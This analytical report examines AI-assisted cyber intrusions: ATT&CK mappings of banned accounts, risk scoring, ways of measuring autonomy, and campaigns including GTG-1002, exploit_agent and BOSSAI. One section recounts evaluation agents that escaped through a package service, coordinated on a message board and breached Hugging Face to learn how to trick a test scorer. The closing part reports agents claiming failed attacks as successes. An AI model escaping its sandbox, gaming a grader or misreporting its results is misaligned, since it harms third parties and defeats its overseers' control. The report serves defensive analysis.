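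The error would mislead anyone who reused the table. A defender who looked up AML.T0043 to learn about stolen keys would find a technique for crafting inputs that fool a model. The error doesn't cast doubt on the intrusion itself, which other evidence supports. The table lists only six techniques, so it gives little support to the headline figure of more than 50 ATT&CK techniques in under ten hours. Judging by the two counts for GTG-1002, another analyst might well have reached a different total.

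### The 832 banned accounts

The largest published mapping of AI misuse is the study by Guru and colleagues, which covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic summarised the activity of each account, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques and sub-techniques, across all 14 tactics. The largest category, Defense Evasion, covered 84.4 per cent of the accounts. It no longer exists under that name, because version 19 replaced version 18 five weeks before the study appeared in June 2026.

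Malware development was the most common sub-technique, and 560 accounts (67.3 per cent) used Claude for it. Nearly as many (64.7 per cent) used Claude to disguise files or code, and about 55 per cent used it to disable or get around security tools. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques.

Work inside a victim's network was rarer. Fifty-four accounts (6.5 per cent) used Claude for lateral movement, and the tactic made up only 0.7 per cent of all observations. That is roughly 97 observations, or an average of fewer than two per account.

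This does not show that attackers seldom use AI inside networks. Anthropic bans accounts when it catches them, so someone banned while still writing malware never gets to use Claude for the later stages. Anthropic also would not see the later stages if a group wrote its malware with Claude and then switched to a downloaded model or ordinary tools.

Guru and colleagues describe a subtle change between the first and second halves of the year. Observations of account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist on a system) rose by 8.9 per cent, and automated exfiltration rose by 6.2 per cent. Development of attack tools and other capabilities fell by 12 per cent, and phishing fell by 8.6 per cent. All four changes fit a move towards live intrusions, but the overall pattern changed little, and preparation was still far more common.

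### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score. It is the sum of three parts:

score = threat (0–35) + vulnerability (0–35) + impact (0–30)

Threat covers the account holder's intent, skill, efforts to avoid detection and any links to known groups. Vulnerability, in an unusual use of the term, means the model's capacity to help with the harm requested, together with the risk of the interface used. Impact is the actual or potential damage.

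Guru and colleagues add the scores for threat, vulnerability and impact because they want to know which accounts deserve attention. Security teams often multiply them instead, which makes the total zero if any factor is zero. That makes sense for judging whether an attack will succeed, but it can hide an account Anthropic would want to notice. For example, if a person builds working malware with Claude but Anthropic finds no victim, the account might get 25 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact. It would score 55 by addition and zero by multiplication.

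Adding the scores also has a drawback. Someone with no clear intent who accidentally makes a self-spreading program might get 5 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact, which is also 55. The two accounts call for different responses, but the total doesn't distinguish them. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

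The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that more people, including some with little skill, are using AI in live operations. They accept that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic got better at finding serious intruders, or at recording what they did, the share would rise even if attackers had not changed. The size of the rise also depends on the cutoff between low and medium risk, because a small increase in scores can move many accounts across it if they are already close.

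Selecting accounts by level of detail is another limit, because an account used for a long intrusion probably leaves more to map than one used for a single phishing email. The paper reports that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but this selection can show only how the mix of selected accounts changed. The paper also treats accounts and actors as the same thing, but the two can differ considerably, since GTG-1002 spread its tasks across many accounts.

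Some of the study's findings may come partly from how the risk score is built. Lateral movement was the strongest marker of high risk. Accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. But lateral movement is also among the activities weighted most heavily in the score, so those accounts would be expected to score higher.

Guru and colleagues checked for this kind of circularity in one place. Technical skill is part of the threat score, so they removed it and compared it with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, so skill accounts for about 8 per cent (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest. The ranking of accounts hardly changed without skill, and the top six stayed in the same order.

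The study concludes that skill is a weak guide to how much an attacker gains from AI. That may be right, but Claude graded skill from each person's prompts and tool use, so it could underrate an expert who delegates well and types very little. Grading errors would lower the measured correlation between skill and gain even if skill mattered a good deal.

Accounts that used only chat, only programmatic access or only coding agents had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles, even though the score is designed to give the most points to coding agents and programmatic access. It is unclear whether the interface adds few points to the total or whether people using chat scored higher on other factors.

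### Why GTG-1002 scored 100

GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 and used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had a comparable range, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. The central result is that, across the whole study, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27. A defender who ranked attackers by the number of ATT&CK techniques they used would have placed GTG-1002 well above the median account but behind several low-risk ones.

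A student who asks Claude about many attack techniques can produce a long list of them without breaking into any system. GTG-1002's list was shorter than some, but Claude carried out the techniques against real organisations and used the results of one to start the next. For example, it found credentials and used them to move through a victim's cloud systems.

Guru and colleagues also argue that orchestration explains the high score, but the evidence for this is weaker. To reach 100, an account needs full marks for threat, vulnerability and impact, and none of these directly measures how well the attacker's scaffolding links steps together. A state-linked group that broke into governments and critical infrastructure would score very highly on threat and impact however it organised the work. The points for using a coding agent don't set the group apart either, because 80 per cent of the accounts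 had misused Claude Code.

Better evidence would come from comparing groups with similar aims and victims, some with an orchestrator and some without. Guru and colleagues discuss only one orchestrated campaign in any depth. Their account of how GTG-1002 worked gives good reason to think orchestration matters, but the score adds little further evidence.

### Whether orchestration needs an entry

Guru and colleagues end their study by proposing that ATT&CK add cross-cutting categories, which could apply to any tactic. All 13,873 observations fitted existing categories, but the researchers argue that ATT&CK has no entry for the behavior that made some attackers the most dangerous. Examples include running a whole chain of stages, changing direction in response to what an agent finds, and acting without waiting for a person. Anthropic is meanwhile developing its own detection signals for such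 patterns. If every company does this separately, their definitions will differ and their figures won't be comparable.

*AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, a report by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an attacker who used commercial AI to compromise 11 government organisations and a city's water utility in Mexico between December 2025 and February 2026. Dragos reports that the AI identified a neighbouring industrial control environment although nobody had prompted it to look for one, and considers this the most notable part of the intrusion. Analysts can use ATT&CK to record that the system was discovered, but the framework has no obvious way to record that the idea came from the AI.

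The objection is that ATT&CK records what attackers do, whoever or whatever does it. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) summarises MITRE's position as being that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but doesn't change the underlying actions. Hermes Codex's *Decoding the MITRE ATT&CK v19 Update*, a personal blog, gives a similar account. On this view, the fact that every one of Anthropic's observations had a place in ATT&CK counts in its favour. ATT&CK has no entry for working in a team of ten or for working quickly, and using an agent is arguably just another way of doing both.

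Defenders have a practical reason to agree. Marlow's security staff can see that someone read a file and used the key in it, but they usually can't see whether an agent or a person chose to do so. Vectra AI's *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection* argues that the techniques that mark the most dangerous accounts are visible inside a victim's network and already have identifiers. Vectra has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells a product that detects those techniques, but the point holds for anyone with good logs. The catalogue is supposed to be based on observation, and defenders would often have to guess from timing and style whether an entry for orchestration applied.

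ATT&CK covers tools more than the objection implies. It has had an entry for obtaining AI tools since 11 March 2024, according to Y-Security's reproduction of the entry, *T1588.007 Artificial Intelligence*. The entry belongs to Resource Development, a tactic for preparations that victims rarely see. Building a framework that divides an intrusion among agents is also preparation done by people, and it could go in the same tactic without changing ATT&CK's purpose.

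Who chose or approved a step is information about how someone used a technique, and it can vary within one campaign, as it did between GTG-1002's phases. An optional field on each observation, with "unknown" as a permitted answer, would record this with less distortion than a new technique called something like "autonomous decision", which an analyst would have to attach to nearly everything an agent did. AI companies could often fill in the field from their logs, but incident responders would mostly have to choose "unknown".

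MITRE began adding AI-related material before Anthropic made its proposal. Version 19 introduced the techniques Generate Content and Query Public AI Services, the latter for attackers who use AI in research and planning. According to Hermes Codex, version 19 also added LAMEHUG, malware that queries a language model while it runs, and the entry for GTG-1002. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, a data file for displaying that entry, is also marked as version 19. In June, Anthropic said it was discussing further changes with MITRE.

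Version 20 followed in October. MITRE says the release includes "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques", and its new campaigns include an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, apparently the one that Dragos describes. The Enterprise part gained five techniques and four sub-techniques in total, including any unrelated to AI. The number of tactics stayed at 15 and the kinds of entry did not change, so MITRE has expanded its coverage of AI without adding the cross-cutting categories that Anthropic asked for.

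Attack Flow, another MITRE project, deals with part of the problem. It links the evidence from an incident into a connected sequence, according to *Blog Posts* from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which developed it. An analyst could use it to show that the key from Marlow's file server opened the bookings database, a connection that a list of techniques leaves out. She would still have to find out whether an agent or an operator decided to try the key there, and add that herself.

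## How autonomous a campaign is and how that is measured

ATT&CK has no standard field for who made a decision, so companies often describe the AI's part in a campaign with a percentage. Anthropic, for instance, estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of GTG-1002's tactical work independently. Such a percentage doesn't fully measure autonomy. It could be a share of the actions or of the time, and neither shows how many decisions people made or how much those decisions mattered.

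### Four measures of one break-in

Suppose agents break into Marlow Shipping with 2,000 tool calls over five hours. The operator makes six decisions, which take her fifteen minutes in total.

The agents' share of the work in the same break-in depends on how it is measured. If every tool call and every decision counts as one action, the agents did 99.7 per cent of the work (2,000 out of 2,006). Grouping the tool calls into 50 tasks, such as mapping the file server, lowers their share to 89 per cent (50 out of 56). Measured by time, it is 95 per cent.

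The operator made six decisions, but they were not equally important. Without the decision to attack Marlow, there would have been no campaign. Letting an agent retry a failed sign-in made almost no difference. A decision's weight is how much the campaign would have changed if the person had decided otherwise.

Anthropic doesn't define "tactical work" or explain what it counted. Counting requests would probably have put Claude's share well above 90 per cent, because there were thousands of requests at the peak and perhaps half a dozen human decisions per target. Anthropic therefore seems to have grouped the requests or made an overall judgment.

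### People's share of the time

The operator's share of the working time can be roughly calculated for two parts of the GTG-1002 campaign, using times that Anthropic published. If the operator works for *h* minutes and Claude for *a* minutes, the operator's share is *h* / (*h* + *a*). The lowest estimate uses the shortest human time and the longest AI time, and the highest uses the longest human time and the shortest AI time.

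| Example | Claude's time | Operator's time | Lowest human share | Highest human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 0.8% (2 of 242 minutes) | 14.3% (10 of 70 minutes) |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1.4% (5 of 365 minutes) | 14.3% (20 of 140 minutes) |

The narrower range of 3 to 5 per cent assumes that longer runs were followed by longer reviews. That is plausible, because a longer run gives the reviewer more to read, but the published figures alone are consistent with anything from about 1 to 14 per cent.

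Anthropic separately estimates that people supplied 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort. That range slightly overlaps the one from the examples, but only if operators were at their slowest when Claude was at its fastest. More likely, Anthropic's larger estimate includes work outside the examples, such as restarting interrupted jobs or sending Claude back to do more. Both examples also describe successful runs, while most of the campaign's attempts failed and may well have taken up more of a person's time.

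Building the framework is harder to fit into the estimate. At the slowest published times, the two examples together took 30 minutes of an operator's time and ten hours of Claude's, so the human share was 4.8 per cent. Two more hours of human work per target would raise it to 20 per cent (150 minutes out of 750). Over thirty targets, that is 60 hours, or about a week and a half of one person's work. Since most attacks ended early, Claude worked fewer hours than this, and less than 60 hours of extra human work would have brought the share to 20 per cent.

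Nobody has published how long the framework took to build. If it took more than a week or two, which seems likely for work that Klein called "human intensive", Anthropic's estimate must leave out some of that time. Anthropic may have been unable to count it, because the company could see only what the operators did with Claude.

Anthropic's percentages for the AI's share of tactical work and people's share of total effort also add up to exactly 100. People did most of the strategic work, so their share of total effort should be larger than their share of tactical work. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic made one rough estimate and expressed it in two ways.

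The operator's share of the time would be an odd measure of autonomy even if it were exact. Suppose she spends ten minutes reviewing a four-hour run, which is 4 per cent of the combined time. If a faster model does the same job in one hour, her share rises to 14 per cent, and the run looks less autonomous even though she does no more work. The share also doesn't show how busy she is. At ten minutes per four-hour run, she could supervise 24 runs at once and be fully occupied, while her share of each stayed at 4 per cent.

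### The weight of a decision

Counting decisions avoids some of these problems but creates another, because one decision can cover many cases. If Marlow's attackers approve each use of a stolen password, they might make thirty decisions in an afternoon. If they set a standing rule instead, that counts as one decision, even though they lose only the chance to refuse a particular password.

The weight of a human decision, meaning how much it changed what happened, is the most important measure of who was in charge and the hardest to quantify. GTG-1002's choice of a target determined who was attacked. Its approval to exploit mattered much less if the operators always agreed, and an outsider can't rank the approvals by weight without a count of refusals.

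The percentage of work done by people doesn't measure how important their decisions were, however carefully it is calculated. People can do a small share of the work and still make the decisions that direct a campaign. In GTG-1002's case, a few minutes of human time included choosing the victim and deciding what to steal, and that would be true whether those minutes made up 1 per cent of the total or 14.

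### Ten levels of automation

Engineers had the same difficulty long before AI agents existed. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan, the human-factors researcher, and William Verplank published a scale of automation for undersea vehicles that people operate from a distance. Instead of measuring shares, it describes how a person and a machine divide a decision. In paraphrase, its ten levels are:

| Level | What the machine does | Person's position |
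|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts | In the loop |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Recommends one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person | On the loop, if the person is watching |
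| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked | Usually out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it is programmed to judge that necessary | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the person | Out of the loop |

The last column adds three terms common in debates about autonomous weapons. A person is in the loop if the work waits for their decision, on the loop if they supervise the machine as it works and can stop it, and out of the loop if they are not in a position to step in. These terms match the ten levels only approximately, because they depend on what the person is actually doing. For example, an operator who is asleep is out of the loop even if the agent sends a message after every step.

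The GTG-1002 campaign involved several levels of autonomy. Its operators chose targets themselves, which is level 1. Claude asked to exploit a target and waited for approval, which is level 5. Inside a victim's network, except on the most sensitive systems, Claude tested stolen credentials and reported afterwards, which is roughly level 7. Anthropic similarly says that the AI's autonomy increased as the phases went on.

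GTG-20006's automatic rebuilding of its malware was at level 7 or 8, depending on whether the agents reported each new version or waited for someone to look. The recorded session of the DeepSeek-based agent also looks like level 7 or 8, though the operator's later messages may be missing from the record. The notebook intrusion that Clark studied can't be assigned a level, because no record shows whether a person approved any of the steps.

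In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens proposed separately rating how automated four functions are: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Separate ratings suit intrusion campaigns because an agent may search a network and sort the results without help, then wait for a person to decide before acting on them. An overall rating would either hide the automated search or make the decision look automated too.

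The scale describes who makes and carries out decisions once there is a task, but it doesn't cover who set the task. This limit matters for the boldest claims about AI hacking, because a system could run at level 10 for a week and still be doing exactly what its owner built it to do.

### Google's six-hour case

Google Threat Intelligence Group tracks attackers for Google, which sells security services and makes the Gemini models that some of those attackers use. The 8 September 2026 edition of the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a theft of thousands of credentials in under six hours.

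According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then built a multi-agent framework from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions. The agents scanned other organisations for weaknesses, collected credentials and handled errors, all without an operator.

"Planned, built and run in six hours" describes the speed fairly but leaves out some of the human work. The agents followed written playbooks that somebody had prepared in advance, and the six hours don't include the time spent writing them. The criminal also carried out the first break-in. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* initially credits the agents with that step but later attributes it to the threat actor, as SiliconANGLE does. Morris's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack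 Workflow* also says that a person gained access before the agents were used.

The scanning and harvesting were at level 7 or 8 on the scale, but a person chose to steal credentials in bulk. With so many possible victims, the criminal had little reason to pick them one by one. The decisions that mattered most were to start the campaign and to run it from a victim's cloud systems, where the traffic would look legitimate.

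Google's September edition, quoted in Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals*, describes attackers creating systems that make decisions "without the need for human oversight". It also says Google had not seen a fully autonomous attack. Both statements can be true, since an agent may scan networks without oversight and still depend on a person for access. The same edition describes a group with suspected links to China that used Gemini to design a framework for running the early steps of an intrusion by itself. The group tried to build the framework but did not succeed, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved.

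Reports differ on what exactly Google had not seen, and the difference became important two months later. SiliconANGLE reported that Google had not observed "fully autonomous attack pipelines" used against real targets. CyberInsider reported, more narrowly, that Google had not observed attackers running autonomous systems that find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker.

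### exploit_agent

In the November edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a framework it calls exploit_agent, found on an exposed server. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) explains that the framework compared the code of popular web applications before and after each security update. The changes can reveal the flaw that an update was meant to fix, and many organisations are slow to install updates. When the framework identified a likely flaw, it drafted an attack and launched it automatically.

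Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, quotes Google as saying that attackers had fully automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop". These are early parts of an intrusion, and the quoted sentence does not mention what came after them. Otto reports more broadly that there was no human in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion", and the headline of Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) is broader still.

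The table sets out who did each part of the operation, as far as the published accounts allow.

| Part of the operation | Who did it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Building the framework | People, perhaps with a coding model's help | Someone had connected several models to it |
| Configuring it | A person | A comment tells the user where to enter API keys |
| Choosing which software to watch | Not reported | None |
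| Finding flaws and writing attacks | AI models | Google's description of the framework |
| Launching the attacks | The framework, automatically | Google's description of the framework |
| Choosing victims | Unclear | Victim data points to French media, entertainment and education sites |
| Work after the break-in | Unclear | Scripts for it were on the same server |
| Using the stolen data | Not reported | None |

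The configuration comment, written in Russian, is an instruction to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat", so somebody had to set the system up and give it access to the models. The wording also sounds like a coding assistant's reply to a person who has just pasted keys into a conversation. If it is, an AI wrote part of the framework while a person directed it, but a human developer could have left the same note for a colleague.

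Google's information about victims is good evidence that the operation harmed real organisations, but weaker evidence that exploit_agent did all of the harm. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords, exploring internal networks and installing webshells (small programs that let an intruder control a web server). An operator could have run any of these scripts by hand. Neither Riley nor Otto reports how Google connected a particular victim to an automatically launched attack.

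It is also unclear whether a person chose the French victims. Riley reports that the operator appeared from the data to be most interested in French sites, which would mean that a person aimed the system at them. But those sites may simply have been the ones running the software the framework was watching, in which case a person chose the software and that choice determined the victims. Either choice would have a large effect on the campaign, and a person would need to make it only once.

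It is also unclear how often exploit_agent succeeded. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed attacks appeared within days of the 21 October fixes for two flaws in PHP, a common web programming language. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. Those attacks came from many people, not from exploit_agent, but a system that launches every attack automatically can also fail most of the time.

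Riley presents the November case as the first exception to Google's September statement. That is right if the statement was about fully autonomous attacks in general. If CyberInsider's narrower version of the statement is accurate, exploit_agent isn't an exception, because it attacks flaws that the software's maker has already fixed. According to Riley, Google thinks attackers may find exploiting such flaws a more efficient use of language models than searching for unknown ones.

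The case is still an important step. In a 2016 competition held by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems had found, attacked and repaired software flaws, but only against one another and on software written for the contest. "Fully autonomous" there meant that the teams did not intervene after building their systems. In the same sense, exploit_agent appears to have been autonomous between a software update and an attack, at about level 8. The same Google report also describes public frameworks found in other live intrusions, where Riley says attackers used them to automate separate steps.

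### An intrusion that nobody ordered

In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, unlike every case so far, no person wanted the systems broken into. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attack on 16 July as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company did not know which model had carried out the attack or who was behind it, and reported it to the police. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

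OpenAI had been testing models on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The test ran in an environment without direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. Agents that made no progress with the intended method began looking for other ways to get the answers.

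From 8 July, agents reached the internet through a service meant only to supply them with software packages. They also used it to leave messages for one another. In several separate test runs, agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material useful for their tasks. They found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already public and combined them with flaws in the company's systems. On 11 July they started running commands there, and in under 13 hours they went from one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. By the time Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, they had copied four private code repositories and some internal data.

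OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended, and nothing published suggests that anyone there asked for an attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

Outsiders have checked some of this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that 700 took part in the attack. An internal research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5 per cent.

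The investigators also read the reasoning that agents wrote as they worked. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Others were looking for solutions to particular tasks or credentials they could use. OpenAI's account puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. In both accounts, the agents broke in to cheat on a test and targeted Hugging Face only because it seemed useful for that.

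The origin of the attack is well established, because evidence from the two companies matched. OpenAI found credentials among its agents' files that Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The agents' motives are a little less certain, because a model's written reasoning may not fully explain why it acted. OpenAI did not pay the outside investigators, but their agreement with it limited them to studying the agents' behavior, and they did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or response. Nearly all their data covered a single week.

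By three of the four measures, this is as autonomous as an intrusion can be. AI agents took all the known actions and did all the work, and people made no decisions about how the attack should proceed. It belongs at or near level 10. OpenAI's staff were on the loop for the test, because they could have ended the runs at any time, but out of the loop for the intrusion, because they didn't know it was under way.

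Weighting human decisions by their importance changes how autonomous this campaign appears. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were already misusing the package service, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service, shut down that copy of it and fixed the weaknesses it knew of. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents began the activity that led to Hugging Face.

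Stopping the June run might not have prevented the attack, because the agents later used a different flaw in the package service. Leaving the evaluations off on 7 July would at least have delayed it. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. These decisions did more to determine whether an attack happened than many of the approvals that GTG-1002's operators gave. Unlike those approvals, they were not authorisation points, because nobody at OpenAI was deciding whether to attack Hugging Face.

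In the OpenAI attack, people supplied only the goal, which was to solve the test, and the agents chose Hugging Face as a victim in pursuit of that goal. Otto writes that the attack "did not appear aimed at specific targets", which is accurate only in that no person chose the target. In the other campaigns, choosing the victim is the decision people have kept most consistently.

The case also shows why pace alone is a poor measure of autonomy. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, in roughly 6,280 clusters, between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. The average of one action every 22 seconds is close to Unit 42's figure for a person at a keyboard, one input every 23.9 seconds, so it would fit a single human intruder working without a break. The average also hides bursts of activity and quiet periods, and it leaves out any actions that Hugging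 Face could not recover. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face corrected its first description of the time span to say that the recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, including two and a half inside its own systems.

Hugging Face had thousands of recorded actions to examine before it published its first account, and it correctly concluded that agents had carried out the whole attack. But it still described "the attacker" as someone who had chosen a model and directed it to attack the company. A victim's logs would not normally rule that out, because an agent sent to steal data and an agent cheating on a test can leave the same traces.

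## What the staged structure shows about AI-assisted offence

Someone wanted the break-in in every campaign described so far except the Hugging Face intrusion, which nobody ordered. Analysts have drawn four conclusions from the campaigns that someone wanted: AI helps attackers mostly by joining ordinary tools together, it lets one operator handle more victims, an attacker's skill no longer reveals who the attacker is, and AI-run intrusions are becoming common. The evidence is much better for some of these conclusions than for others.

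### Joining ordinary tools together

Attackers had workable tools for most stages of an intrusion long before AI agents, but people had to connect them. At Marlow Shipping, one program could find an out-of-date file server and another could copy its contents. Somebody still had to read the files, notice the technician's key and think of trying it on the bookings database. An agent can now do that part. If most of what attackers gain from AI comes from this, defenders should expect more of the attacks they already know, carried out faster.

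Most of the published cases fit this pattern. GTG-1002 used open-source tools, and Anthropic reports that none of the operations in its September 2026 account depended on an entirely new technique. TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division, studied three servers that attackers had left exposed during campaigns against Japanese organisations. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) quotes TrendAI's conclusion that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

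There are exceptions. GTG-10007 used agents to search for unknown flaws, and the hacktivist GTG-50029 used Claude to develop an attack on an undocumented flaw in website software. The attack worked on at least four sites. Anthropic's statement is still true if "technique" means the kind of attack, because people have broken into websites through software flaws for decades. But the sites' owners could not have installed a fix, because nobody had reported the flaw.

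The evidence for this argument also comes from models that are not the best at finding flaws. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models. Irregular's testers have seen GPT-6 Astra find previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and attackers with unrestricted access to a model that capable might rely much more on such flaws.

### Whether AI explains the rise in zero-days

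According to Otto, Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. If AI found most of the additional zero-days, the argument understates how much new attacks matter.

August was unusual, with 22 exploited zero-days. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 in all of 2025 and 78 in 2024, and the record was 100 in 2023. The average of 11 a month comes from a Google study that runs to the end of August. If that average includes August's 22, the other seven months averaged just over nine, not far above the 2025 level. Google counts flaws, not attacks, and one attack can use several. Riley reports that attackers combined two flaws in PaperCut's print-server software in late August, which would add two to the total.

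Nobody has tied the increase to AI, because the monthly counts don't record how an attacker found a flaw. Earlier in 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. Google thinks it may have prevented the attack. One identified case can't account for a rise of several a month, though attackers may have found other flaws with AI and left no sign of it.

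There are other possible explanations. Defenders may have become better at noticing zero-day attacks, and more flaws of every kind are being disclosed. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. The public records have no standard label for flaws that AI discovered, so they can't show which explanation is right.

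Google connects AI more closely with flaws that software makers have already fixed than with zero-days. Its *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), the source of the monthly averages, attributes the growth in exploitation to the rapid use of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days" (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*).

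The figures support this only narrowly. Attackers exploited 127 flaws in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, a rise from 10.6 to 17.6 a month. Zero-days rose from eight to 11 a month. If the totals include every zero-day, zero-days made up about three of the seven extra flaws a month, and flaws that were already public the other four.

The evidence of AI use is somewhat stronger for flaws that are already public. Riley reports that security researchers used language models to produce working attacks on the PaperCut flaws within a day of disclosure. The security company GreyNoise believes that attackers also used them in a campaign that began four days after disclosure and hit hundreds of organisations. Google says only that it is "possible" that attackers find AI more useful for known flaws than for discovering new ones.

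Fast exploitation doesn't prove that attackers used AI. Markovic describes a case in which an AI research agent found a serious flaw in remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more did so within a week. Nothing in Markovic's account shows that any of the six groups used AI to exploit it.

Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23 per cent of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Many of the rest are minor or hard to use, but attackers clearly have enough flaws to break in. They still need to turn a flaw into access to a particular organisation, and then turn that access into something valuable. Agents mostly helped with these two steps in the documented campaigns, so the zero-day counts don't overturn the argument.

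### How many victims one operator can handle

A group has limited operator attention, and each victim takes up some of it. If agents reduce the amount each victim requires, the same group can attack more victims. Anthropic argues that this also makes it worthwhile to attack targets that would once have yielded too little for the effort.

In the simplest model, an operator who works *H* minutes a day and spends *m* minutes on each target can handle *H*/*m* targets a day. Suppose she works 480 minutes a day, and attacking Marlow by hand would take her two full days. With agents doing most of the work, she might need only ten minutes per target to choose it, read a report and approve the next step, so she could handle 48 targets a day.

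But the agents may also create work. If they return 20 findings for each target and she spends five minutes checking each one, *m* rises from 10 to 110 minutes. She can then handle only about four targets a day. That is still far more than one every two days, but checking false findings removes most of the gain.

Several of Anthropic's cases fit the argument. GTG-50020 found one way of attacking an AI company and then tried it, with small changes, on about thirty such companies in roughly four days. But large victim counts can have other causes. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Most of that reach came from the provider's access to its customers' data, which a thief without AI could also have exploited.

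### One operator, twelve agents and hundreds of targets

*BOSSAI*, which the security company Acronis published in November 2026 and named after the attacker's system, provides a better test. Acronis found the server that someone in Taiwan used to run 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The targets included emergency services, banks, universities and military systems. The server held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations and the operator's command history, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026).

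The agents collected data from or gained access to about ten organisations in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand. The most serious theft was of emergency dispatch records from seven Taipei districts, which gave the time, type and street-level location of each incident. If "hundreds" of targets means 300, the agents succeeded at about 3 per cent of them.

In Thailand, the agents identified 489 potential targets at 45 institutions and took data from three universities. They also went after five targets connected with Taiwan's emergency services and got into one, a supplier of dispatch technology. At another of the five, a scanning tool reported a critical flaw that did not exist.

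GTG-50029, the lone hacktivist, did much better, gaining internal access at 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist used Claude. The Taiwanese operator fell back on weaker models running locally because commercial models mostly refused to carry out attacks. The better model may explain some of the difference, but the hacktivist also had a much shorter target list and a political interest in the organisations on it.

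The Taiwanese operator's attention still limited the campaign. Acronis found that the agents sometimes produced more material than one person could handle. It also describes the agents as working together, but The Hacker News reports that they did not communicate with each other, so the operator had to paste one agent's output into another. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) adds that some agents reported failed attacks as successes.

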